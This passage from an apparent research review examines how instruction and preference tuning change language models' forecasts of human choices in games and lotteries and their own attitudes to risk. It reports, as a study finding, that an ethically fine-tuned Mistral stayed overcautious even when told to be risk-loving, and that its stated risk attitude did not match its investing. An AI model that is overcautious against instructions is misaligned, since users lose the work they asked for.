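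The base models' lead grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap between the two correlations was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The gap rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation and from 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated classic games. Shapira and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that larger base models learn more about human behaviour, which gives tuning more to distort. The comparison requires a base version, so all 120 pairs are open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies can run the comparison on commercial models whose base versions are unavailable.

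### Where tuned models predict better

Tuned models won in settings without any history between the players:

| Setting | Base wins | Tuned wins |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |

The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

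The one-shot games came from a set of 2,416 games with about 93,000 human decisions. Each player chooses once between two actions. The games fall into 12 types, including the prisoner's dilemma, and tuned models predicted human decisions better than untuned models in all 12.

Shapira and colleagues compared these predictions with Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two players each get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would get more if they both cooperated. In some games the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the players choose at random with particular probabilities.

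People's choices in the one-shot games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium probabilities. The average correlation was 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models normative, meaning that they predict what people ought to do or would approve of, which is accurate when people behave that way. Over several rounds, people also bluff, retaliate and return favours, and the tuned models' predictions get worse.

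The 57 to 14 result for one-shot games is less secure than the results for repeated games because the paper's figures conflict. The appendix lists each model's correlation with people's choices, and none is above 0.16. No pair with correlations that low could have passed the 0.3 filter, yet the paper reports 71 pairs after filtering. Either the filter worked differently for these games or the appendix lists the wrong numbers.

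Nash equilibrium is also a poor standard for some of the games. A third of them have more than one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and for these Shapira and colleagues used the mixed equilibrium, in which players do randomise. Suppose two players get $2 each if both choose A, $1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses A only a third of the time, because that makes the other player indifferent between A and B. Most people would presumably choose A, and most advisers would presumably recommend it. A model that predicted A would move away from the mixed equilibrium, even though A is both the likely choice and the likely advice.

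### Are tuned models normative?

"Normative" can mean two things in this argument: what raters approve of, which Shapira and colleagues describe as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, or what game theory prescribes. These conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where raters would presumably approve of cooperation but the equilibrium is to defect. Evidence that tuned models are closer to equilibrium therefore does not show that they have learned what raters approve of.

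Tuned models don't reliably cooperate when they play games themselves. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one another for 200 rounds in games where each player gains by free-riding on the others, or where cooperation is risky. When the models could see up to 40 past rounds, the tuned versions cooperated less on average than the base versions in all six games with two actions. A model's own play can differ from its predictions of people, but this finding makes it less likely that the prediction results arose because tuning taught the models to cooperate in general.

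Shapira and colleagues do not report whether tuned models' predictions for the repeated games were closer to equilibrium. That comparison would test their explanation most directly. Their results show that tuned models predict these decisions badly, but not whether this is because the models predict that people will follow a norm.

Narrowing alone doesn't seem to explain the results either, although Shapira and colleagues connect them with preference collapse. The simplest form of narrowing would push a forecast of 60% towards 100% and a forecast of 40% towards zero, but keep the forecasts in the same order. The correlation would then rarely change from clearly positive to clearly negative, as it did for Llama-3.1-70B in bargaining. Tuning must also have changed which offers the model expected people to accept.

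Base models may have an advantage in repeated games that is unrelated to norms. The prompt contains the participant's earlier moves, and base models are trained to continue patterns in text. If a buyer has bought in nine rounds out of ten, continuing the pattern is a good forecast. This could help with persuasion and the classic games, but it is less useful in bargaining and negotiation, where accepting an offer ends the game, so every earlier move is a refusal. Base models also predicted decisions much better than tuned models in bargaining and negotiation, so copying earlier moves cannot fully explain their advantage.

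Tuned models may predict choices better in one-shot games, lotteries and first rounds because they understand the task better. Predicting a choice from a payoff table requires knowing what the numbers mean, and instruction tuning gives models practice with questions of this kind. A transcript of several rounds gives the base model some of the same help by showing how the game works. This would explain the tuned models' lead without any shift towards norms. Shapira and colleagues do rule out the simpler explanation that tuning merely damages the models, because damage should have made their predictions worse everywhere.

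### Predicting choices between lotteries

The lottery data are the closest in this study to the choice between $40 and a gamble. Between 28 and 31 people answered each of 1,001 problems, such as a choice between two gambles with different prizes and odds. In 62 of 90 pairs, the tuned model's forecasts correlated more strongly with the share of people choosing each gamble. Tuning therefore did not generally make models worse at predicting risky choices, at least for these models and this measure.

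The size of the improvement depended heavily on the base model:

| Model | Correlation with people's lottery choices, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Gemma and Yi improved greatly from a low starting point. Most base models that already had a correlation of at least 0.7 did slightly worse after tuning, and most of these were Qwen models. This pattern fits the explanation that tuning improves task understanding, because models that already had it would have little to gain. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the base models a few solved lottery problems before asking for forecasts. If those forecasts matched the tuned models', that would suggest tuning had mainly taught the models how to approach the question.

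Shapira and colleagues describe lotteries as a setting where people more or less follow normative theory. But in choices13k, the lottery dataset from the previous section, the majority turned down the option with the higher expected value in about a quarter of problems. A tuned model could predict people better because its forecasts moved towards expected value, or because it became better at predicting which gambles people avoid. To separate these explanations, researchers would also need to correlate each model's forecasts with expected value, and Shapira and colleagues don't report that correlation.

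These results also don't show whether tuning narrows the spread of predicted choices, because correlation doesn't detect that. Shapira and colleagues have both the forecasts and the human shares, so they could measure the distance between them directly. With about 30 people per problem, each human share has a standard error of up to about nine percentage points, but the error in a forecast of 99% for a 70/30 split would still be detectable.

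### Questions on which people divide

Hu and colleagues measured that distance in SimBench, their test of how well models predict the way people divide between answers. Each score compares the model's total variation distance (TVD) from people's answers with that of a uniform forecast, which gives every option the same probability:

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform))

In the $40 choice, where 70 of 100 people take the sure sum, the uniform forecast is 20 points off. A forecast of 60% is 10 points off and scores 50. A forecast of 100% is 30 points off and scores −50, although it names the majority's choice. (The benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

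For 13 pairs of base and tuned models, Hu and colleagues compared the change in score from tuning with how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which equals 1 when people split evenly between all the options. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.94. This correlation seems to describe averages over groups of questions, and individual questions varied far more.

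With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The 70/30 split in the running example has an entropy of 0.88, so it falls in the range where tuning made predictions worse on average. If 85 of 100 people prefer the 90% chance of $100, the entropy is 0.61, which is in the range where tuning helped. However, Hu and colleagues combined many kinds of question and don't report the same comparison for gambles alone.

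The base models' lead on divisive questions may come partly from a lack of information about how people choose. A model that always forecasts 50/50 uses no such information, yet its error falls from 35 points when people split 85/15 to 20 points at 70/30 and zero at 50/50. Base models' predictions also improved as disagreement grew, and some barely beat the uniform forecast overall. Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.2 before tuning and 16.6 after.

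Tuned models showed the opposite trend, with larger errors where people disagreed more, as we would expect if the models' forecasts were too one-sided. This trend is better evidence that tuning loses the spread of human choices than the correlations for the repeated games are.

Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning made the models' forecasts less spread out, which lowered their scores by 1.74 points on average. Tuning's other effects, probably including better instruction-following, raised scores by 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. The split between these effects depends on a statistical model that cannot rule out other differences between base and tuned models.

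One such difference is that the researchers read the forecasts from base models' next-word probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages. They asked for percentages because every tuned model they checked scored much worse, often far below zero, when they used its next-word probabilities. A tuned model's stated percentages can therefore roughly match how people divide even when the probabilities of its own answers do not.

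In the repeated games, Shapira and colleagues used next-word probabilities for both tuned and untuned models. Asking the tuned models for percentages instead might have narrowed the gap. But the method can't explain the whole pattern, because tuned models predicted lottery choices better than untuned ones with the same method.

The two studies also found different effects of model size. In SimBench, tuned models above about 10 billion parameters generally scored higher than their base versions, while smaller ones often scored lower. Tuning raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 13.3 to 27.6 but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's from 8.8 to −12.0. Shapira and colleagues found that larger models lost more from tuning. The results may differ because SimBench uses single questions without any history, or because larger models are better at expressing a forecast in percentages.

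### Separating the stages of training

Both studies compare base models with finished assistants, so they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Some of the "aligned" models may have had no preference tuning. For example, Shapira and colleagues include DeepSeekMath-7B Instruct, which Liu, Du and colleagues classify as having only instruction tuning.

SimBench includes a comparison by training stage, which Hu and colleagues list in their full results but don't analyse separately. They tested three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute. The final version adds reinforcement learning after DPO.

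| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Scores fell after instruction tuning in all three sizes, but the method also changed at this step, from next-word probabilities to stated percentages. The later columns all use stated percentages, so they show the effect of preference tuning more clearly. DPO raised the score by 30 points for the 13B model and by 8.5 for the 32B model, and lowered it by 8 for the 7B model. The last stage changed each score by less than two points.

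This is evidence that preference tuning does not cause most of the loss in predictive accuracy, at least in OLMo 2. The 13B result also suggests that the scores depend on more than what the model has learned about people. DPO is unlikely to have restored information about how people answer surveys that instruction tuning had removed. The model may instead have been bad at writing sensible percentages until DPO improved its answers. The scores also average over all questions, so DPO could have made predictions worse on questions that divide people while improving them on questions where most people agree.

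The apparent effect of tuning on the 7B model depends heavily on the measure. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the model's correlation with people's lottery choices rose from 0.26 before tuning to 0.58 after, while its SimBench score fell by 24 points. These results don't contradict each other, because the questions and the ways of obtaining forecasts differ, but either one alone would be misleading about what tuning did to the model.

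Liu, Du and colleagues also compare training stages, in seven model families, but they study how models play rather than how they predict people. They let each model see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after instruction tuning and 11 points after preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the change in how models responded to history therefore appeared before preference tuning or reinforcement learning began. If the same is true of how models predict people, the tuned models' failures in repeated games may come mainly from instruction tuning, which trains them to imitate example answers. Repeating the prediction experiment with copies of the models saved after each stage would test this.

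## How tuning changes the choices models make themselves

The study by Shapira and colleagues looked at what models predict about other people. Tuning could also change what models choose for themselves, moving them towards expected value, caution or stronger versions of human biases. More of the evidence supports a shift towards caution than towards expected value, but little of it separates the effects of preference tuning from those of other training.

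### Choices that are easier to predict

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compares two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with their tuned "Instruct" versions. It also tests Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The models first answered a 13-question test of risk tolerance that financial planners use. One question offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. Choosing the cash earns one point and choosing the 5% chance earns four, so someone who maximises expected value would score as highly risk-tolerant on this question. Both tuned models scored slightly lower on the test than their base versions, which if anything suggests a small move away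 from maximising expected value.

The models then chose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery had two possible payoffs, with an average between $100 and $1,000. In one set of 10,000 pairs the two averages were equal, and in another they usually differed. Wang and colleagues assumed that a model takes the riskier option with probability

P(riskier option) = σ(s · (U(riskier) − U(safer)))

where U is an option's expected utility and s measures how sharply the model responds to a difference. They fitted several families of utility function to each model's choices and checked how many new choices each fit predicted. The table gives the result for the best-fitting family.

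| Model | Questionnaire score | Choices predicted, averages differ | Choices predicted, averages equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 70% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 74% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 60% | 56% |

The tuned Llama is much more predictable than its base version. Part of the difference may be that tuning made its answers to the same question less varied. If a model picks the safer option 70% of the time on every question, no formula can predict more than 70% of its choices, however stable its preferences are. Giving the models each pair of options many times would show how much of the base model's unpredictability comes from varying answers to the same question.

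The comparison for Qwen is less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried seven families of utility function on the pairs with different averages. For six of them, the base and tuned models have the same reported accuracy to two decimal places. Two models making thousands of separate choices are unlikely to match that closely, so some of the figures are probably copying errors. The whole improvement from 75% to 83% depends on the seventh family.

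### Regular but not risk-neutral

A model's choices, like a person's, can be regular without maximising expected value. Someone who always takes the safer option is as predictable as someone who always takes the option with the higher average. When two options had equal averages, so that expected value favoured neither, the best formula still predicted 83% of the tuned Llama's choices.

That formula, called Epstein-Zin utility, normally describes decisions spread over time. As Wang and colleagues apply it to a single lottery, it comes down to this, apart from some constants that don't affect the ranking:

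value = (Σ pᵢ · xᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here pᵢ is the probability of payoff xᵢ and α measures risk aversion. At α = 0 the value is the average payoff. Setting α = 0.5 gives the square-root utility from the $40 example, and a higher α means more caution. The estimate for the tuned Llama is 3.5. A chooser with that α would value a coin toss between $50 and $150 at about $64, although it pays $100 on average.

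The estimate for base Llama is 0.9, with a wide uncertainty range (roughly 0 to 1.9) that still excludes 3.5. Taken at face value, tuning made Llama considerably more risk-averse. For Qwen, the coin toss is worth about $91 to the base model and $92 to the tuned one, so tuning hardly changed its risk aversion.

There is a problem with the fitting, though. A more familiar family, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), ranks single lotteries exactly as the formula above does when its coefficient equals α, so it should have predicted the tuned Llama's choices equally well, but its accuracy was only 56%. CRRA may have failed because, with so much curvature, the utilities of sums in the hundreds differ by only a few millionths, and the estimation method discouraged the huge value of s needed to detect such differences. The first formula's success is still evidence of risk aversion, but the failure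 of the others doesn't show that the model's preferences are unusual.

The abstract also states that "RLHF-aligned" models fit utility functions worse than instruction-tuned ones, but the paper doesn't label any of the six models as RLHF-aligned. The claim presumably refers to the mathematics model and the distilled reasoning model, the only poorly fitting models that aren't base models, though neither is an obvious example of RLHF. The paper counts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among the instruction-tuned models that fit well, yet its appendix describes that model as trained to align with human preferences. The distilled model was also limited to 50 tokens per answer, which left it little room to reason before choosing. These results therefore can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning.

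### Training on choices made by a formula

In the second half of the study, Wang and colleagues chose a utility function, used it to decide which lottery in each pair was better, and trained the models on those decisions. This is the closest available test of idealised preference data, because every judgement came from a formula rather than from a person's own taste for risk.

Wang and colleagues trained each model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to produce the letter of the option that the formula ranked higher. In DPO, that letter was the chosen answer and the other letter was the rejected one. The table covers five of the six target functions, omitting the one from prospect theory, and shows the value each assigns to the coin toss between $50 and $150. Two of the targets belong to another family, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and their values assume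 that payoffs were divided by 250, as Wang and colleagues report for that family.

| Target function | Value of the coin toss | Agreement with the target after DPO, six models | Highest agreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, −5 (risk-seeking) | $134 | 94–98% | 99.9% |
| CARA, 0.1 (almost risk-neutral) | $99.50 | 88–96% | 98.7% |
| CRRA, 0.71 | $90 | 86–94% | 96.8% |
| CARA, 2 | $90 | 86–92% | 98.6% |
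| CRRA, 1 | $87 | 85–92% | 94.3% |

The highest possible agreement is below 100% because the formula's decisions included some randomness.

The almost risk-neutral target matters most for the claim about expected value. When the training data nearly always favoured the option with the higher average, all six models learned to choose that option in at least 88% of new pairs. But DPO could also make them risk-seeking or cautious, depending on the judgements used in training, and it showed no sign of a built-in pull towards expected value.

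DPO agreed with the target more often than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes did badly, with agreement as low as 58%. Putting up to 40 of the formula's decisions in the prompt, without any training, did not help.

High agreement with a target can overstate how precisely a model has adopted it, because different utility functions often prefer the same lottery. If one option pays far more on average and is only slightly riskier, a risk-neutral chooser and a moderately cautious one will both take it. Tests on unfamiliar questions are more informative because they show whether models trained on different targets choose differently.

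With four lotteries to choose from instead of two, the models trained with DPO matched their targets in 71% to 94% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. On the financial planners' questionnaire, training on the risk-seeking target raised every model's score by 2.6 to 5.4 points. Training on the most cautious CRRA target lowered every score by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, possibly because the models were already fairly cautious.

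Wang and colleagues also gave versions of Qwen2.5-7B a questionnaire about risks in five areas of life. The version trained to seek risk in lotteries was the most willing to take other financial risks, such as betting a day's income on a horse race, and tended to rate risks as less serious. Its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less.

This experiment supports one step of the argument about raters, that preference tuning can make a model choose by expected value if the judgements consistently favour it. It can't show whether human raters give such judgements. Unlike ordinary preference data, the training data consisted entirely of choices between gambles. Because every judgement came from a single formula, the experiment also didn't test what happens when raters disagree 70/30.

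### Ethical training and caution

Developers ask raters about lotteries far less often than they ask whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a paper presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, tested whether training on those qualities changes how a model handles money.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on 178 examples from a public benchmark: 58 on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness and 61 on honesty. In a typical example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the approved answer is a refusal. None of the examples was meant to teach investing. Fine-tuning had the largest effects on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which started with the weakest ethical training, so the researchers trained more copies of it, each on one of the three qualities.

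The models rated their willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. They also decided how much of $10 to bet, picked one of six gambles numbered from safest to riskiest, and divided money between an index fund and a government bond. The table gives Mistral's average answers over 100 attempts.

| Task | Before | All three qualities | Harmless only | Helpful only | Honest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
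| Willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 |
| Dollars bet (0–10) | 5.65 | 1.05 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 |
| Gamble chosen (1–6) | 4.50 | 2.00 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Investment in the index fund (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 |

Training on all three qualities together made Mistral more cautious on every task and moved it away from maximising expected value on at least two. Among the six gambles, options 5 and 6 tie for the highest average payoff at $36, but the trained model always chose option 2, which averages $30. The index fund returned 9.08% on average and the bond 4.25%, so an expected-value maximiser would have put everything in the fund.

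The $10 bet is harder to interpret because its prompt is ambiguous. It describes a 33% chance "to win two and a half times the amount you bet" and a 67% chance of losing the bet. If winners also keep their stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average. If the prize includes the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average. A model that maximised expected value would bet everything under the first reading and nothing under the second. OpenAI's o1-preview, which the study tested without further training, bet $4.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $4.85. Because bets were limited to $10, a standard deviation that large means nearly all of them were close to zero or $10.

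Training on each quality separately had mixed effects. Helpfulness alone raised Mistral's stated willingness to take risks and its investment in the index fund, and honesty alone also raised the investment. Yet when researchers asked the trained models directly whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, each answered "risk-averse" all 100 times. A model's stated attitude to risk can evidently differ from how it invests.

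The variety of answers shrank too. The standard deviation of Mistral's choices among the six gambles fell from 1.74 to zero after training on all three qualities, while its choices moved away from the highest expected value.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng argue that the caution is hard to override. When told to be risk-loving, the fully trained Mistral still bet nothing and chose the second-safest gamble, although its self-reported willingness to take risks rose. This resistance to prompts is not a general result of tuning, since Wang and colleagues found the tuned models easier to steer than the base ones. Switching from a cautious prompt to an aggressive one raised the questionnaire score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 14.7 to 42.2, but raised the base version's score only from 21.4 to 31.2.

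Some of Mistral's caution may come from damage done by the training. On a separate test of abilities, its score fell from 70% to 17% for judging sentiment and from 33% to 10% for riddles. A damaged model that answered "B" to every list of options would look risk-averse here, because option B was always the second-safest gamble. The other four models kept most of their abilities, so this explanation applies less to them.

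Across all five models, a ten-point rise in the ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% drop in appetite for risk, depending on the task. In the betting task, this meant betting about 81 cents less of the $10. The regressions use more than 2,000 answers per task, but these come from only five trained models, and Mistral's ethics score changed by far the most. GPT-4o was already near the top of the ethics scale, and its score fell slightly. The link is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

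Before any of this training, the researchers had compared 50 existing models. Safer models tended to be more cautious, but on two of the tasks, the models' safety ranking accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how they ranked. Average bets ranged from nothing for two of Google's small Gemma models to $9.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if ordinary tuning pushed models towards one attitude to risk, other influences could still explain much of the difference between them.

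### How close this training is to preference tuning

The training in *AI as Decision-Maker* covers the qualities that raters typically judge, but unlike RLHF and DPO, it taught the models to imitate approved answers, as in instruction tuning, with no reward model and no comparison of answers in the training objective. The researchers justify this by noting that supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of RLHF. The dataset was also very small for preference tuning, and the "base" models were already finished assistants.

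The study is therefore better evidence about how ethical examples change a model than about how optimisation affects disagreement. It does show that a model's choices about money can change without any training examples about gambles. If ordinary raters reward answers like those in the ethical examples, preference tuning could produce the same caution. Testing that would require training one model on comparisons that favour harmless answers and another on the same number of comparisons about something unrelated, such as prose style.

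The researchers also had Mistral read transcripts of large American companies' calls with investors and forecast whether each company would spend more on equipment and buildings. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average forecast was 0.124 before training and 0.001 after training on all three qualities. They interpret this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. But "no change" and "no information is provided" both score zero, so the trained model may just have given the second answer more often. Forecasts from copies trained on a single quality were more strongly related to the companies' later spending than the original model's forecasts were.

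### The certainty effect

People often prefer certainty in a way that a consistent attitude to risk can't explain. Many people choose $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000. But when both probabilities are divided by four, many of the same people choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000.

No utility function allows both choices. If winning nothing counts as zero utility, each option's expected utility in the second pair is a quarter of what it was in the first, so if the $3,000 option is higher in the first pair, it is higher in the second too. An expected-value maximiser would choose the $4,000 option both times, and a consistently cautious person would choose the $3,000 option both times.

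In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) measured the certainty effect by taking the share of answers that chose the smaller prize when it was certain and subtracting the share that chose it when it was not. People who show the effect have a positive score, while those who choose the smaller prize both times or neither time score zero. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) added the open model OLMo-7B.

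| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, tuned as text-davinci-002 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3, tuned as text-davinci-003 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.00 | −0.13 |

Comparing the two GPT-3 descendants comes closest here to testing preference tuning. *Instructed to Bias* treats text-davinci-002 as instruction-tuned and text-davinci-003 as also trained with RLHF, and attributes the rise from 0.24 to 0.67 to RLHF. But OpenAI did not publish exactly how it trained these models, so they may differ in other ways. The increase for T5 was not statistically significant.

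A base model can score zero without choosing rationally. In a related test with consumer products, base GPT-3 picked the last option on the list almost every time. A model that did the same with gambles would score zero if the researchers varied the order evenly. Base Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the researchers first showed it a few examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt. The tuned model scored about the same without examples. Tuning may therefore have revealed a bias that Mistral already had, by helping it interpret the question correctly. The other base models stayed near zero even with examples.

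The later study tested where such biases come from by fine-tuning OLMo and T5 on each other's instruction data. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models built on the same base model had more similar patterns of bias than models tuned on the same instruction data. The researchers found the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two public datasets.

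Tuning can still do harm. T5's tendency to accept believable conclusions as logically valid rose from about zero to 0.50 after tuning. But whether tuning strengthens or weakens a bias seems to depend heavily on the base model, which fits the finding that T5 and OLMo moved in opposite directions on the certainty effect. The swapped datasets contained instructions and answers, so the experiment can't show whether tuning on preference comparisons would have a more uniform effect.

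Where tuning strengthened the certainty effect, it moved models' choices away from expected value whenever a guaranteed sum was available. These models also answered without reasoning first, and models that calculate before choosing might well behave differently. GPT-4 already scored lower than text-davinci-003 (0.20 against 0.43) when both saw one example.

### Refusing to act in moral dilemmas

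Moral dilemmas can set the best overall outcome against a rule, such as one against harming someone to save others. People tend to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. A model that maximised the expected benefit to everyone involved would not have this bias.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models have a stronger bias towards inaction than people do. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 answered the same 22 dilemmas as a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models answered sometimes as advisers and sometimes in the role of a research participant, and they usually endorsed doing nothing. In other dilemmas, which set self-interest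 against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people.

Most of the models also tended to answer "no", which people did not. Suppose someone could save several lives by breaking a promise. A model that tends to say "no" would advise them to keep the promise if they asked "Should I break it?" and to break it if they asked "Should I keep it?" If every question in a study is about whether to act, this tendency looks the same as omission bias. Cheung and colleagues varied the wording in a second study and still found a preference for inaction.

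All such comparisons call for caution. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and they conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the omission and yes–no biases appeared across different models, prompts and kinds of dilemma, which makes it less likely that a single choice of labels produced them.

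Cheung and colleagues attribute these biases to the fine-tuning that turns models into chatbots. That includes instruction tuning as well as preference tuning, so the biases may not come from raters. Raters could plausibly have this effect, since advice to cause harm looks worse than advice to stay out of it, even when more people would die if the user stayed out. To test this, researchers would have to ask raters to compare the two kinds of advice.

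## Training on recorded human choices

If tuned models differ from people because of their training, training them on records of what people actually chose should bring them closer. If it doesn't, the models may be unable to represent how people's choices vary. Three studies from 2025 ran versions of this test on gambles, survey questions and psychology experiments, and in all three, training brought the models closer to people.

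Standard preference tuning turns a 70/30 split into near-unanimity even when raters approve of exactly what they would choose, so recorded choices are not enough by themselves. Preference matching and Soft Preference Learning keep the raters' comparisons and change only the objective, while the three studies also change the data.

The simplest suitable objective is the one that developers already use for base models. The penalty for each recorded choice is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to that choice. If 70 of 100 people take the $40 and the model gives that choice a probability of q, the average penalty is

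L(q) = −0.7 · ln q − 0.3 · ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A forecast of 99.98%, the optimum of preference tuning at β = 0.1, has an average penalty of 2.56, much higher than the 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

### Gambles

Zhu, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, on the choices13k dataset. They used 13,102 entries for training and 1,462 for testing, and kept repeats of the same problem in the same set. The prompt tells the model to act as a psychological theorist and estimate the percentage of people choosing each option, so the model is predicting people's choices.

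They compared three training methods. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write the recorded percentages. A variant ignored errors on all the text except those percentages. In the third method, reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a forecast, and earned

reward = 1 − |forecast share − human share|

plus a smaller reward for the right format. In the $40 choice, a forecast of 70% earns 1 and a forecast of 100% earns 0.7. Reinforcement learning still favours the highest-scoring answer, but that answer is now a statement of how people divide.

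The reward works only because it scores each forecast against the share of people who made each choice. If the researchers had used one randomly chosen person's decision instead, the reward, like accuracy, would have trained the model to follow the majority.

On the test problems, the mean squared errors were 0.0144 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.0155 for the variant and 0.0148 for reinforcement learning, and the differences were not statistically significant. The main results show Qwen's error before training only on a graph. For comparison, on a slightly different selection of these problems, forecasting 50% every time has an error of about 0.05, and GPT-4o's reasoned estimates of the shares had an error of 0.13. A small tuned model can therefore learn to predict how people divide between gambles it has not seen. The best specialised neural network, which receives the payoffs and probabilities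 as numbers, has a slightly lower error of 0.0113.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of the training data by replacing the human shares with the choices of an expected-value maximiser. The model quickly learned to reason by computing and comparing expected values. When it was trained on the human shares, its reasoning included risk aversion about as often as expected value. The model and the algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the data. Wang and colleagues also found that the training data mattered when they trained models on a utility function's decisions.

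The reinforcement learning failed at first. The model ended up computing both expected values and then forecasting 50% for every problem. Changing the reward to squared error didn't help, and neither did a bonus for varied forecasts.

The cause was a scaling step. For each problem, the model writes 12 answers, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original algorithm also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. If the answers to one problem score between 0.80 and 0.82 and the answers to another score between 0.4 and 0.9, the division makes the trivial differences in the first group count as much as the large ones in the second. Removing the step solved the problem. Training towards human choices therefore doesn't guarantee a human spread, because an apparently minor choice in the algorithm can still destroy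 it.

The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge that a model already has. They base this on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which did not compute expected values in its reasoning and predicted people's choices much less accurately after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. If they are right, Qwen's earlier tuning had not erased its knowledge of human choices. The supervised results are weaker evidence on this point, because 13,000 examples may be enough to teach a model the pattern from scratch.

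These results cover only predictions of risky choices. They don't show whether the training made Qwen a worse assistant.

### Survey answers

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. For each question, they calculated how the answers divided within each of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, college graduates or Republicans. Each prompt named a group and asked a question, and the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters were its forecast of how that group's answers divided.

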